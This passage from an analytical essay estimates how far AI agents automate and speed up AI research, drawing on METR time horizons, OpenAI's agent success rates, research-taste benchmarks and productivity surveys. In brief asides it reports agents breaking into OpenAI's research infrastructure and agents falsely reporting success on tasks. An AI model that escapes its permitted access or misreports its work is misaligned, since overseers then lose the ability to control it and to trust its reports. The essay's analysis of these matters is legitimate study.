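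Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. This can be consistent with the doubling times above. When the slope is fitted separately for each month, OpenAI's 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes in March to 16 minutes in October, while the 50% horizon more than doubled. The agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length.

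That conclusion is fragile, however, because it depends on extending a curve fitted to tasks of two to eight hours down to a quarter of an hour. If success on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October had been 33% instead of 35%, the same method would have given an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. Slightly worse performance on long tasks would thus have raised the estimate by about half. An estimate based directly on short tasks wouldn't have this problem, and OpenAI could easily provide one.

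Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same is true of OpenAI's tasks, a small gain in reliability could move its 80% horizon from around 12 minutes to 30. Much of Naam's ratio would then come from a range in which task length has little effect on difficulty.

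### How much of the gap can the objections explain?

Naam's use of the ECI is open to an obvious objection, which he lists and answers. Epoch AI built the index because a single benchmark can only compare models for which it is neither too easy nor too hard. Combining many benchmarks solves that problem but doesn't establish that a high score means a long horizon. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours is also far outside the range where anyone can check the conversion. With GPT-5's slope, it corresponds to a 50% horizon of nearly 150 hours, about nine times the length above which METR calls its measurements unreliable.

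But the conversion would have to be very wrong to explain the whole gap. The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, and a 131-day doubling time means 2.8 doublings a year, so one doubling corresponds to about 5 points. A ratio of 33 is about five doublings, so the conversion would have to be off by about 25 points to produce it.

METR's own estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which doesn't rely on the ECI, is a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. If the model's curve is as steep as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon is about two hours, which is ten times Naam's figure for OpenAI. At 50% success, the ratio is only about five. These comparisons somewhat understate the gap because they use a model from June and research tasks from the autumn, when OpenAI had better models. But they suggest that Naam's ECI conversion and 80% threshold make the gap look considerably larger than it does at 50%.

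Even if Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google, that can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because each ratio compares a company's agents with estimates for that company's own models. Such a lead could mean that real tasks at Anthropic come closer to the forecasts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an investigation in which METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A year at twice the old pace would add one extra year's progress, or a factor of about seven at METR's 131-day rate. Even if OpenAI had made no such gain, Anthropic's lead would be too small to close a 33-fold gap.

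Nobody outside Anthropic can check how its agents do on real tasks. The company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Naam is right to complain that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

Impossible tasks are a more serious problem for his comparison. METR removes tasks that are confusing or broken, but a researcher can ask for something that nobody could do. For example, she may ask an agent to find the bug that made an experiment fail when the real problem was a bad idea. If 20% of a researcher's requests are impossible, even a perfect agent could complete at most 80% of them, so an 80% horizon would mean very little.

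If one in five of OpenAI's delegated tasks in October was impossible, regardless of length, agents would have finished 57.5% of the feasible two-to-four-hour tasks and about 44% of the feasible four-to-eight-hour ones. Their 50% horizon on feasible tasks would be 4.1 hours and their 80% horizon about 44 minutes, compared with 2.2 hours and 16 minutes without the correction. If two in five were impossible, the horizons would be 7.4 hours and 2.4 hours, not far from METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two in five seems high for work that researchers thought worth delegating, but OpenAI hasn't published anything that rules it out. Success rates on very short tasks would help estimate the share, because impossible requests would keep those rates below 100% too.

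OpenAI's count of unaided successes is also stricter than METR's measure in one respect. Nobody interrupts an agent during METR's test, so it has a chance to notice its own mistakes, whereas a task at OpenAI doesn't count as an unaided success if a person steps in first. If half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI still involved an intervention in October, the total success rate on those tasks was about 70%, and the 50% horizon for an agent with occasional human help was at least 13 hours. The proportion may well have fallen below half by then, but counting only unaided successes could explain a large part of the difference between OpenAI's figures and METR's.

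Researchers have shifted towards delegating harder work, while METR gives successive models the same tasks, which could explain why the gap appears to widen. But researchers also delegated more of the work that agents do well. OpenAI reported that the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring training runs grew notably between January and August.

The mix of work could have a very large effect on the horizon. The success rate was 79% for checks on training runs and 25% for code for serving models, a gap of 2.4 in log-odds. If the two kinds of tasks were equally long, GPT-5's slope would imply a difference of more than four doublings, making the horizon for the checks about 20 times longer. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A single horizon for "research at OpenAI" therefore averages over very different abilities,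 and even a modest shift in the mix could change it noticeably.

The most convincing explanation for the gap is that METR's tasks are cleaner than real work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. Code can pass every test and still be useless to a colleague, for example because it ignores the project's conventions. OpenAI has also found that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on those in METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America, although people disagree about how to interpret this.

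Companies also train their models heavily on work that resembles METR's tasks. Reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, needs results that can be checked. Epoch AI warns that tasks whose results are harder to verify may not have had the same speedup. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the chart is unlikely to generalise because it measures exactly what the laboratories focus on, whether or not they care about the chart. If this were the only factor, agents should improve much more slowly on real research than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's 80% horizon fits that prediction, but its 50% horizon doesn't.

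Part of the difference may also come from METR's use of contractors who start with little or no knowledge of a project. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire two hours. Someone who already knows the code would be faster. If she took a third of the time, METR's 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol would be less than four hours of her work, much closer to OpenAI's 2.3 hours. OpenAI's classifier estimates how long "a human" would take, without specifying how well that person knows the project.

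Together, these corrections could plausibly explain the gap of about five at 50% success, but probably not the gap of 33 at 80%, unless a large share of the tasks were impossible. Naam therefore has a strong case against reading METR's horizons as the length of real task that an agent can reliably do alone, which METR also warns against. His case against the growth rate is weaker because it depends on the 80% threshold, where the data are most fragile.

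OpenAI's next goal looks much closer on the 50% horizon than on the 80% horizon. If the 50% horizon keeps doubling every 95 to 150 days from 2.3 hours in October 2026, it will reach 24 hours, or three working days, between about September 2027 and March 2028. OpenAI's agents would then finish half of their three-day tasks without help by roughly the date the company has set for an automated researcher. If the 80% horizon keeps growing at its slow pace, agents won't finish 80% of three-day tasks for about ten years. Neither estimate deserves much confidence, but the second will matter more to a company that wants to let agents run expensive experiments unsupervised.

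## Which parts of research do agents do, and which do people still do?

OpenAI's agents write code, fix broken experiments and watch training runs, while people still decide what to research. Forecasters expected AI to take over research in roughly this order: coding, experiments, then the choice of research direction. That order matches fairly well how researchers use agents, but it matches AI's abilities less closely. Agents still fail at some kinds of coding, while the best models have started to beat human experts at designing certain experiments.

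As early as 2024, the researchers Epoch AI interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* thought engineering would be easier to automate than generating ideas, and they expected near-term automation to concentrate on coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, build their forecast around a coding milestone called the Automated Coder. This is a system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is an AI that can do the job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies.

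This order makes sense because a programmer can usually run code and see whether it works within minutes, but it may take a year to find out that a research direction was a bad choice.

### Six phases of AI research

The categories "coding" and "research" are too broad to test the order properly. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) divides the work of a frontier AI company more finely, into six phases and more than sixty tasks. Economists normally track automation with a database of about 1,000 American occupations, but its descriptions of a computer scientist's work are so general that they could fit almost anything an AI researcher does.

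The data filter from the start shows what each phase involves:

| Phase | What it covers | In the filter example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | what to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | choosing to spend a week on data quality |
| Design | research ideas and engineering specifications | planning a comparison of two small models |
| Build | code and datasets | writing the filter |
| Run | training runs, tests, hardware, serving models to users | training both models and watching for faults |
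| Analyze | experiments, models, deployments, outside research | working out whether the filter helped |
| Communicate | findings, feedback, status, decisions | telling the team in charge of the main training run |

Epoch AI split a task further whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. It was especially careful with tasks that need research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will acquire that taste.

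Each task also has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At level 2, AI speeds up parts of the task, but a person mostly leads the work and reviews everything. At level 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person corrects and approves the result. At level 5, it needs little or no human involvement. OpenAI's research intern, which does well-defined tasks under human direction, would be at level 3 or 4, depending on how often someone has to step in.

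The ratings are Epoch AI's own impressions, which it calls quite subjective. The list also describes research as people do it now. AI systems doing research might not need some of the tasks, such as writing a memo of key findings, and they might make progress in ways that no human researcher does. A count of automated tasks could therefore understate or overstate how close a company is to automating the whole process.

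### What researchers use the agents for

In September, OpenAI used this taxonomy to classify its coding agents' tokens. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of training runs. High-level planning was still a very small share of the agents' output.

This looks like the order the forecasters predicted, with agents writing code first, then helping to run experiments, and hardly making any decisions. But researchers would try a coding agent on code first even if it were equally good at everything else. Some kinds of work also produce far more text than others. An agent that writes a short note on a training run every ten minutes writes about 3,000 notes in three weeks, so a few long runs could add a lot to the monitoring category.

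For the same reason, the small share of planning tokens doesn't show that AI plans badly. Plans are short, and even a company with no AI would produce much more code than strategy. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI's contributions to safety and alignment, counted in workweeks, rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. OpenAI links this to new hires, staff who moved into safety work and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. The instruction to move those staff was a decision about direction that could have fit in a paragraph, while the work that followed would fill thousands of pages.

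A classifier would probably label some of the agents' planning as other kinds of work. If an agent's first filter removes too many good pages and the agent decides to try a looser one, it has made a small research decision, but the classifier would most likely label the whole session as coding.

People may also keep decisions that an agent could make well. OpenAI says that people still choose what to research, which findings to follow up, and when to scale up, halt or release a system. Udinmwen quotes the company as saying that humans are "still central to AI development". Part of the reason is surely control, because a company that has just had agents break into its research infrastructure has good reason not to let agents decide which model to train next, however good their suggestions are.

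Still, researchers would probably ask agents what to research more often if the advice were brilliant, and the researchers OpenAI interviewed in November criticised the agents' research judgment. The token share is weak evidence that AI is worse at planning than at coding, and very weak evidence of how much worse. More useful measures would be how often researchers adopt an agent's proposals and whether the resulting experiments turn out as well as those that people propose.

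### Watching a training run and writing serving code

The November figures cover success as well as use, and the success rates fit the forecasters' order less well. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without human intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models and delivers their answers to users. If AI mastered coding before it could help run experiments, the success rate should be higher on the coding tasks.

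In its title, OpenAI calls this unevenness a "jagged frontier", a common phrase for how AI can be excellent at one task and poor at another that seems no harder. Neither of these tasks requires choosing a research direction, and a person would need considerable technical knowledge for both.

Task length may explain part of the difference, since a check might take a person 15 minutes and a change to the serving code five hours. But the two jobs also require different things. To monitor a run, an agent reads many logs and measurements and looks for anything unusual. People find this tedious, but a model can read the thousandth page as carefully as the first. Serving code has to be fast as well as correct, often on many chips at once, and some faults appear only under heavy traffic, which the agent may be unable to reproduce. A human engineer's sense of which job is easier might therefore not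 predict the agent's results.

The figures also depend on how OpenAI counts success. If seven in ten checks found a healthy run, an agent that always reported that everything was fine would be right 70% of the time without catching a single fault. The share of real faults that agents catch would be a better measure. The 25% may understate what agents can do, because any intervention disqualifies the task, and a researcher whose code will reach millions of users has good reason to follow closely and step in early.

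Even so, a gap this wide is a problem for forecasts that treat coding as a single skill. A company wouldn't give up its human software engineers while its agents needed help with three quarters of the serving code. AI could write most of a company's code long before it met the AI Futures Project's definition of an Automated Coder, because the company also needs the rest.

### Can AI tell which experiments are worth running?

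Forecasters expect AI to acquire research taste late, and until recently nobody had a good way to test it separately from coding. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), from P-Zero Research, provides one. It defines taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The test fixes the problem in advance, so it covers only experiment design and interpretation.

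The model under test acts as the researcher. It gets a problem, such as choosing the data on which to train a language model, and describes in words the experiments to run. A separate coding agent, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The researcher can use up to 40 hours of running time on a single H100 chip within 120 hours. Every model has the same coding agent, so being better at programming gives a model little advantage.

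Jaffe and Sherburn gave the same eight problems, budget and coding agent to 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Each expert first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

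The main score is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 20 hours on the chip to reach a certain result and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2x. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of the 20 models, at 2.3x (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). On average, it would have needed about 17 hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40, and it cost roughly a thirtieth as much as the experts. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

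A second measure in the same paper makes this result less striking. The quality of the models' final results relative to the experts', regardless of computing power used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends can differ because experiments usually bring large gains early and small ones later. If an expert spends her last 20 hours on a tiny improvement, a model with only slightly better ideas may reach the same score in half the time. So part of the multiplier's rapid growth could come from models passing human scores at a point where a little extra quality saves many hours.

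The problems also favour AI in a way that real research doesn't, because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose ones with quick feedback and easily verified results. A researcher at OpenAI may have to decide whether to test an idea on a large cluster for a month when small experiments have given conflicting results.

Other tests suggest that AI is weaker at choosing among problems. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked models which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the benchmark's answers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. The test rewards agreement with people rather than being right, so a model with unusually good judgment could lose marks. It also doesn't compare AI's ideas with human ones, because Claude Opus 4.6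 wrote all the proposals.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar division in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but they mostly failed to choose better questions. Although political economy isn't AI research, the result makes it less likely that the weakness in choosing questions is peculiar to one benchmark.

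Choosing a research direction seems to be the last task AI will take over, as the forecasters expected. They were less accurate about the order of the earlier tasks. AI can now design good experiments for a well-defined problem but can't yet reliably write a company's serving code, which suggests that how soon AI can do a task depends more on quick, clear feedback than on whether the task is engineering or research.

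### What would happen if the people left?

Anthropic has charted its research tasks by how far AI automates them. OpenAI's token counts don't measure this, because an agent can produce many tokens on a task while a person still makes every important choice. Mowshowitz reports that the writer Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, which implies that people were still leading it in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly describes how the company delegates a growing share of AI development to Claude but doesn't yet have a system that can design and develop its own successor.

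Levels of automation for individual tasks can't show how much the whole research process depends on people. If AI could do 59 of 60 essential tasks perfectly but couldn't do the last one at all, research might still stop without people.

Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, measures automation by how research progress would change if the people or the AI were removed. AI research reaches **adequacy** when AI could make some progress on its own, however slowly. It reaches **parity** when losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people, and **supremacy** when removing the people would speed progress up. She places full automation somewhat beyond parity, at the point where the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%.

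She uses a comparison with farming to explain why even very useful agents might not reach the first milestone. Farm yields would probably fall by well over 90% without modern machines, but they would fall by 100% without people, because people decide what to plant. Similarly, agents could make researchers many times faster and still achieve nothing without them.

In April 2026, Cotra thought AI research had not reached adequacy. She expected that if agents replaced everyone, they would get catastrophically stuck and progress would halt within weeks. She was far from certain, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance the field a little over several years. She expected AI research to reach adequacy within the next couple of years.

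OpenAI's agents have improved since then, but their success rates alone don't show whether research could continue without people. A project might have five steps of two to four hours each, with each step depending on the one before. At October's rate of 46%, agents that never noticed their failures would complete the whole project about 2% of the time. If they recognised every failure and could try each step up to four times, with a 46% chance of success on each attempt, they would complete it 64% of the time. Real agents would fall between these rates, because the same model fails at some tasks every time and agents sometimes report success when they have failed. Whether research could continue without people may therefore depend more on how well agents recognise their own mistakes than on how often they succeed at first. Agents would also have to choose the next project once they had finished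 those that people had planned.

OpenAI could meet its definition of a research intern without reaching adequacy, since the intern works under human direction. The same is true of the automated researcher it wants by March 2028, which would work under human supervision. Cotra also points out that people probably won't notice when AI first reaches adequacy, because no company would hand over its research to agents that could barely do it. A company could learn something from a smaller trial, such as leaving one minor project entirely to agents for two months.

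OpenAI's survey gives better evidence on parity. The median researcher would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep frontier agents, so for them losing the agents would be about as bad as losing those people. Losing all the people would presumably be much worse than losing the agents, so by this estimate AI research at OpenAI is still short of parity. The question was about single teams, but the answer would have to be very wrong to change that conclusion.

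## How much faster does agent work make researchers?

OpenAI's agents probably make its researchers somewhat less than twice as fast. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of researchers working with and without agents, so this is an informed guess based on one survey question at OpenAI and on measurements elsewhere. Those measurements range from a slight loss to a fourfold gain, depending on the year and the method.

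### What 3.1 agent-workdays means

In one day, ten people do ten workdays of labour. At OpenAI's rate in August 2026, their agents would run for another 31 workdays in that time. If an hour of running time were worth exactly an hour of a researcher's time, the team would get through 41 workdays of work in a day. That would be a speedup of 4.1x rather than 3.1x, because the people's own work still counts.

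An hour of running time can replace far more or far less than an hour of human work. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally take a person two or three days. If all running time were that productive, 3.1 agent-workdays would replace at least 25 human workdays. But an agent that watches a training run overnight might log 12 hours and do work that would take a person one hour.

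Some running time is also duplicated or wasted. A researcher who can't find a bug may give it to four agents and keep whichever fix comes back first. This is a sensible use of her time, but about three quarters of the running time adds nothing. Agents working alone fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and a failing agent may well run longer than a successful one because it keeps trying.

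Someone then has to check the results. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied how 1,819 academic scientists used ChatGPT. They asked the model for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. Checking can also continue after the work seems finished. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that a day later the company withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

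Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, so it also has Claude review proposed changes. The company tested this on past changes and found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website.

### The limit set by unautomated work

Even if agents never failed and nobody had to check their work, the tasks they don't do would limit how fast research could go. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the same argument in 1967 about computers with many processors, and the resulting formula is called Amdahl's law.

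Suppose a project takes one unit of time without AI. Agents take over a share *p* of the work and do it *s* times faster, so that share now takes *p* ÷ *s*. The rest takes 1 − *p*, as before. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the speedup:

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

If agents make 60% of the work in a 100-day project ten times faster, that work would take 6 days instead of 60. People would still spend 40 days on the work agents can't help with, so the project would take 46 days and go about 2.2 times faster. The share of project time spent on work agents can't help with would rise from 40% to 87%.

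| Share of the work agents speed up | 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3x | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| 60% | 1.7x | 2.2x | 2.5x |
| 80% | 2.1x | 3.6x | 5x |
| 90% | 2.5x | 5.3x | 10x |

Once agents are fast, making them faster adds little to the overall speedup. If agents do 60% of the work ten times faster, making them instant raises the overall speedup by only 0.3x, while extending their share to 80% raises it by 1.4x. Time spent checking the agents' work also counts as unautomated work. If checking took ten days in the 100-day project, the total would rise to 56 days and the speedup would fall to 1.8x.

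Because of such bottlenecks, OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to lag behind its own measures of agent use, code and experiments.

However, Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, and they often don't. When code takes little time to write, a researcher may test five versions of an idea instead of spending a day working out which is best. Her work can therefore speed up by more than the formula predicts, if the extra tests are a good substitute for the thinking.

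The mix of work has clearly changed at Anthropic, where the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If coding used to take half of an engineer's time and every project still needed the same mix of coding and other work, even instant coding could only have doubled the number of projects and the amount of code. So engineers must now be writing much more code per project, or taking on projects that consist mostly of code.

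This extra code can't all be as valuable as the old code, and Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Greenblatt, of the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, had earlier guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would become less than 2x as productive. He reasoned that AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code of very low value.

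### METR's two trials

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems, because it compares similar tasks with and without AI. METR ran one between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

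The 2025 result is now mainly of historical interest. METR started a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were becoming common (METR, 2026). It covered more than 800 tasks from ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The new developers' projects were more varied and often smaller or less mature.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
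|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.2x |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both intervals in the second trial are consistent with no effect. But METR thinks the true uplift was probably higher than these estimates, because the people and tasks that would have gained most from AI were often missing. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting anything that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made working without AI even less attractive.

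Tasks missing from the trial could make a large difference to the estimate. If the trial included none of the tasks that AI makes ten times faster, and those tasks would take up 30% of a developer's hours without AI, the true uplift would be about 1.4x for the new developers and 1.7x for the returning ones. The 30% is only illustrative, and METR thinks these selection effects involve a minority of developers and tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a re-analysis of the data, puts the overall speedup at about 6%, or about 20% under assumptions that deliberately favor high speedups.

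These estimates apply less well to OpenAI, whose researchers are probably more like the keen users who stayed out of the trial than the developers who took part. OpenAI's researchers also use much newer agents. METR's second trial began in August 2025, while OpenAI's latest figures are from October 2026.

A new trial wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says this kind of trial is now unreliable. Apart from the missing tasks, many developers work on something else while an agent runs, so they can't easily tell how long each task took them. Some also left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Trials also become more expensive as AI improves, because doing the same tasks without it takes more extra work. METR may try shorter trials with higher pay, or assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. The second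 design would stop people from holding back tasks, but it would make it even harder to recruit people who rely on AI.

Some of Anthropic's eightfold increase in code may come from using more lines for the same work. Developers in METR's first trial wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, although they weren't any faster. Newer models may write longer or shorter code, but at 2.6 times as many lines per task, an eightfold increase in code would be only about a threefold increase in what the code does.

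### Why surveys give higher numbers

Surveys are quick enough to keep up with new models, but people's estimates of their own uplift are much higher than those measured in the trials. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the typical estimate rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, a trend that some forecasters now extrapolate. In one of these surveys, in February 2026, 16 respondents gave estimates from 1.3x to 8x, with a median of 2x. In March, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was "somewhat lower" but finds the overall claim plausible.

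METR reviewed how Anthropic used its February survey in a report on the risks of automated research and concluded that the results provided little evidence. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in such a small sample.

A larger sample doesn't help if most people misjudge their own speed. In METR's first trial, the developers believed AI had cut their time by about 20%, when it had actually increased it by 19%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19/0.8). If Anthropic's researchers made an equally large error, their 4x would really be about 2.7x. Their error may be smaller, because they have much more practice with agents than the developers had in early 2025. But they also work for the company that makes the model, which gives them a reason to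 think well of it.

People may also remember the tasks on which AI helped most. A researcher who used to spend every Monday fixing broken scripts will notice at once that an agent now does it in ten minutes, but she may take longer to notice that she spends the rest of the day waiting for a colleague to approve her next experiment.

Many surveys also ask about speed, but the increase in the value of people's work matters more. Suppose the researcher has a 40-hour job that agents speed up by 2.2x, as in the example above. With AI she can do two such jobs in about 37 hours. She spends the last three hours of her week getting an agent to build a data dashboard that would have taken her 30 hours. Without AI, everything she did that week would have taken 110 hours instead of 40, so she could honestly report a speedup of 2.75x. But she would never have spent 30 hours on a dashboard, and the value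 of her work has only slightly more than doubled.

In a more extreme example from Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that together cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, which implies a speedup of at least 48x if the work took Claude at most a month. The fixes were evidently useful, but they weren't worth four years of an engineer's time, because no company would have paid an engineer to spend that long on them.

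METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported a speedup of 3x, while the medians for three questions about value were between 1.4x and 2x. One asked how many people with the same skills but no AI a team would need to replace the respondent. The gap between speed and value is roughly what one would expect if people were using AI to do a lot of extra work they don't consider very important.

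Even the value estimates may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. METR examined seven respondents who claimed a value gain of 10x or more on at least two questions. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more realistic, though METR admits it may also have made them too sceptical.

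When METR asked respondents to look back, they estimated their gain in value at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x a year later. The first number is higher than the trial would suggest for that time, though the trial tested a different group of people. But a consistent bias would affect both years, so the increase is more believable than either number. The same argument applies less strongly to Anthropic's surveys, because the sample grew from fewer than 20 people to 130 and the new respondents may have been more enthusiastic.

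Another Anthropic measure makes a 4x speedup hard to believe. By Amdahl's law, a researcher becomes four times faster if agents make five sixths of her work ten times faster, or all of it four times faster. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, weighted by the human time each task would take. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad request while a person supervises. AI can also speed up work that people lead, but in March nearly all of a fourfold gain would have had to come from that work.

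Greenblatt doubts the 4x figure too. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he defines a 4x uplift strictly, as AI being as useful to the company as having all its employees work four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. By that standard, he put Anthropic's uplift at about 1.55x with Mythos Preview, and at 1.75x for research engineering alone. He has since privately estimated 1.7x for AI research labour in general, according to the AI Futures Project.

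These are Greenblatt's own judgments, and he has low confidence in them. They are based partly on conversations with Anthropic employees, and he believes that well-informed people there would put the figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x. In February 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that coding models sped up the company's work by only 15% to 20% in total, up from 5% six months before. His staff reported 2x that same month, but Amodei was probably estimating something broader than the speed of individual researchers.

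Scientists outside AI companies give answers similar to those Anthropic's staff gave in February. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026) reports that researchers in an OpenAI trial programme thought the same work, at the same quality, would have taken nearly twice as long without AI. This estimate covers the work they did with AI, so it would include any dashboards.

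### What OpenAI's researchers would give up

OpenAI avoided some of these problems in November by asking its researchers what they would trade for frontier agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff. If six people with agents are as useful as ten without, the uplift is roughly 1.67x. This is close to Greenblatt's 1.7x, but neither number is precise enough for the agreement to mean much.

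The real uplift could easily be lower, because people would presumably give up their least productive colleagues first, and a smaller team spends less time on coordination. If the six who stayed had been doing 75% of the team's work, the agents would only need to make up the other 25%, an uplift of 1.33x. But respondents may also have been reluctant to give up colleagues they like, in which case 40% is too low. The word "frontier" also makes the answers harder to interpret, because anyone who assumed they could still use last year's models was estimating only the advantage of the new ones. The uplift compared with no AI at all would be higher.

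OpenAI also asked how much computing power researchers would give up to keep the agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's share, according to EconoTimes. Agents are therefore worth about as much to a team as 43% more computing power, since a team cut from 100 chips to 70 would need that increase to get back to 100. Researchers would give up a larger share of their colleagues than of their chips, as one would expect if chips are scarce.

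This question is better than most survey questions because it makes people compare AI with something whose value they know. METR asked a similar question about salaries, and the median respondent would have given up 29% of their pay to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the benefit of faster work goes mostly to the employer. Respondents at OpenAI would give up their team's resources instead, which largely removes this problem, but the trade is still hypothetical. METR suggests a version in which respondents really do lose their AI tools for a month with some probability, which would give them a reason to think carefully. OpenAI could try this with a few teams and learn more than it would from collecting more hypothetical answers.

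Agents might also contribute more than saved time. The researchers OpenAI interviewed said people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. Under Amdahl's law, the work left to people limits the overall speedup, and agents will speed up part of that work if they start to help with ideas. In the earlier example, halving the time for the remaining 40% would raise the speedup from 2.2x to 3.8x, more than agents could achieve by doing the other 60% instantly.

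## Has AI progress itself sped up?

AI models have improved faster since autumn 2025, perhaps one and a half times as fast across the industry and about twice as fast at Anthropic. AI is probably part of the reason, but the best evidence for that comes from Anthropic, not OpenAI. The pace of model improvement is the most important sign for forecasts of automated research. Agents can save researchers a lot of time, but that leads to recursive self-improvement only if better models arrive sooner.

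OpenAI's September figures included its agents' success rates on researchers' tasks, but no overall score for its models' capabilities. In November, OpenAI added one, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A company could score its own models too favorably, so Epoch AI's public index, which also covers OpenAI's released models, is a useful check.

### OpenAI's models on the public index

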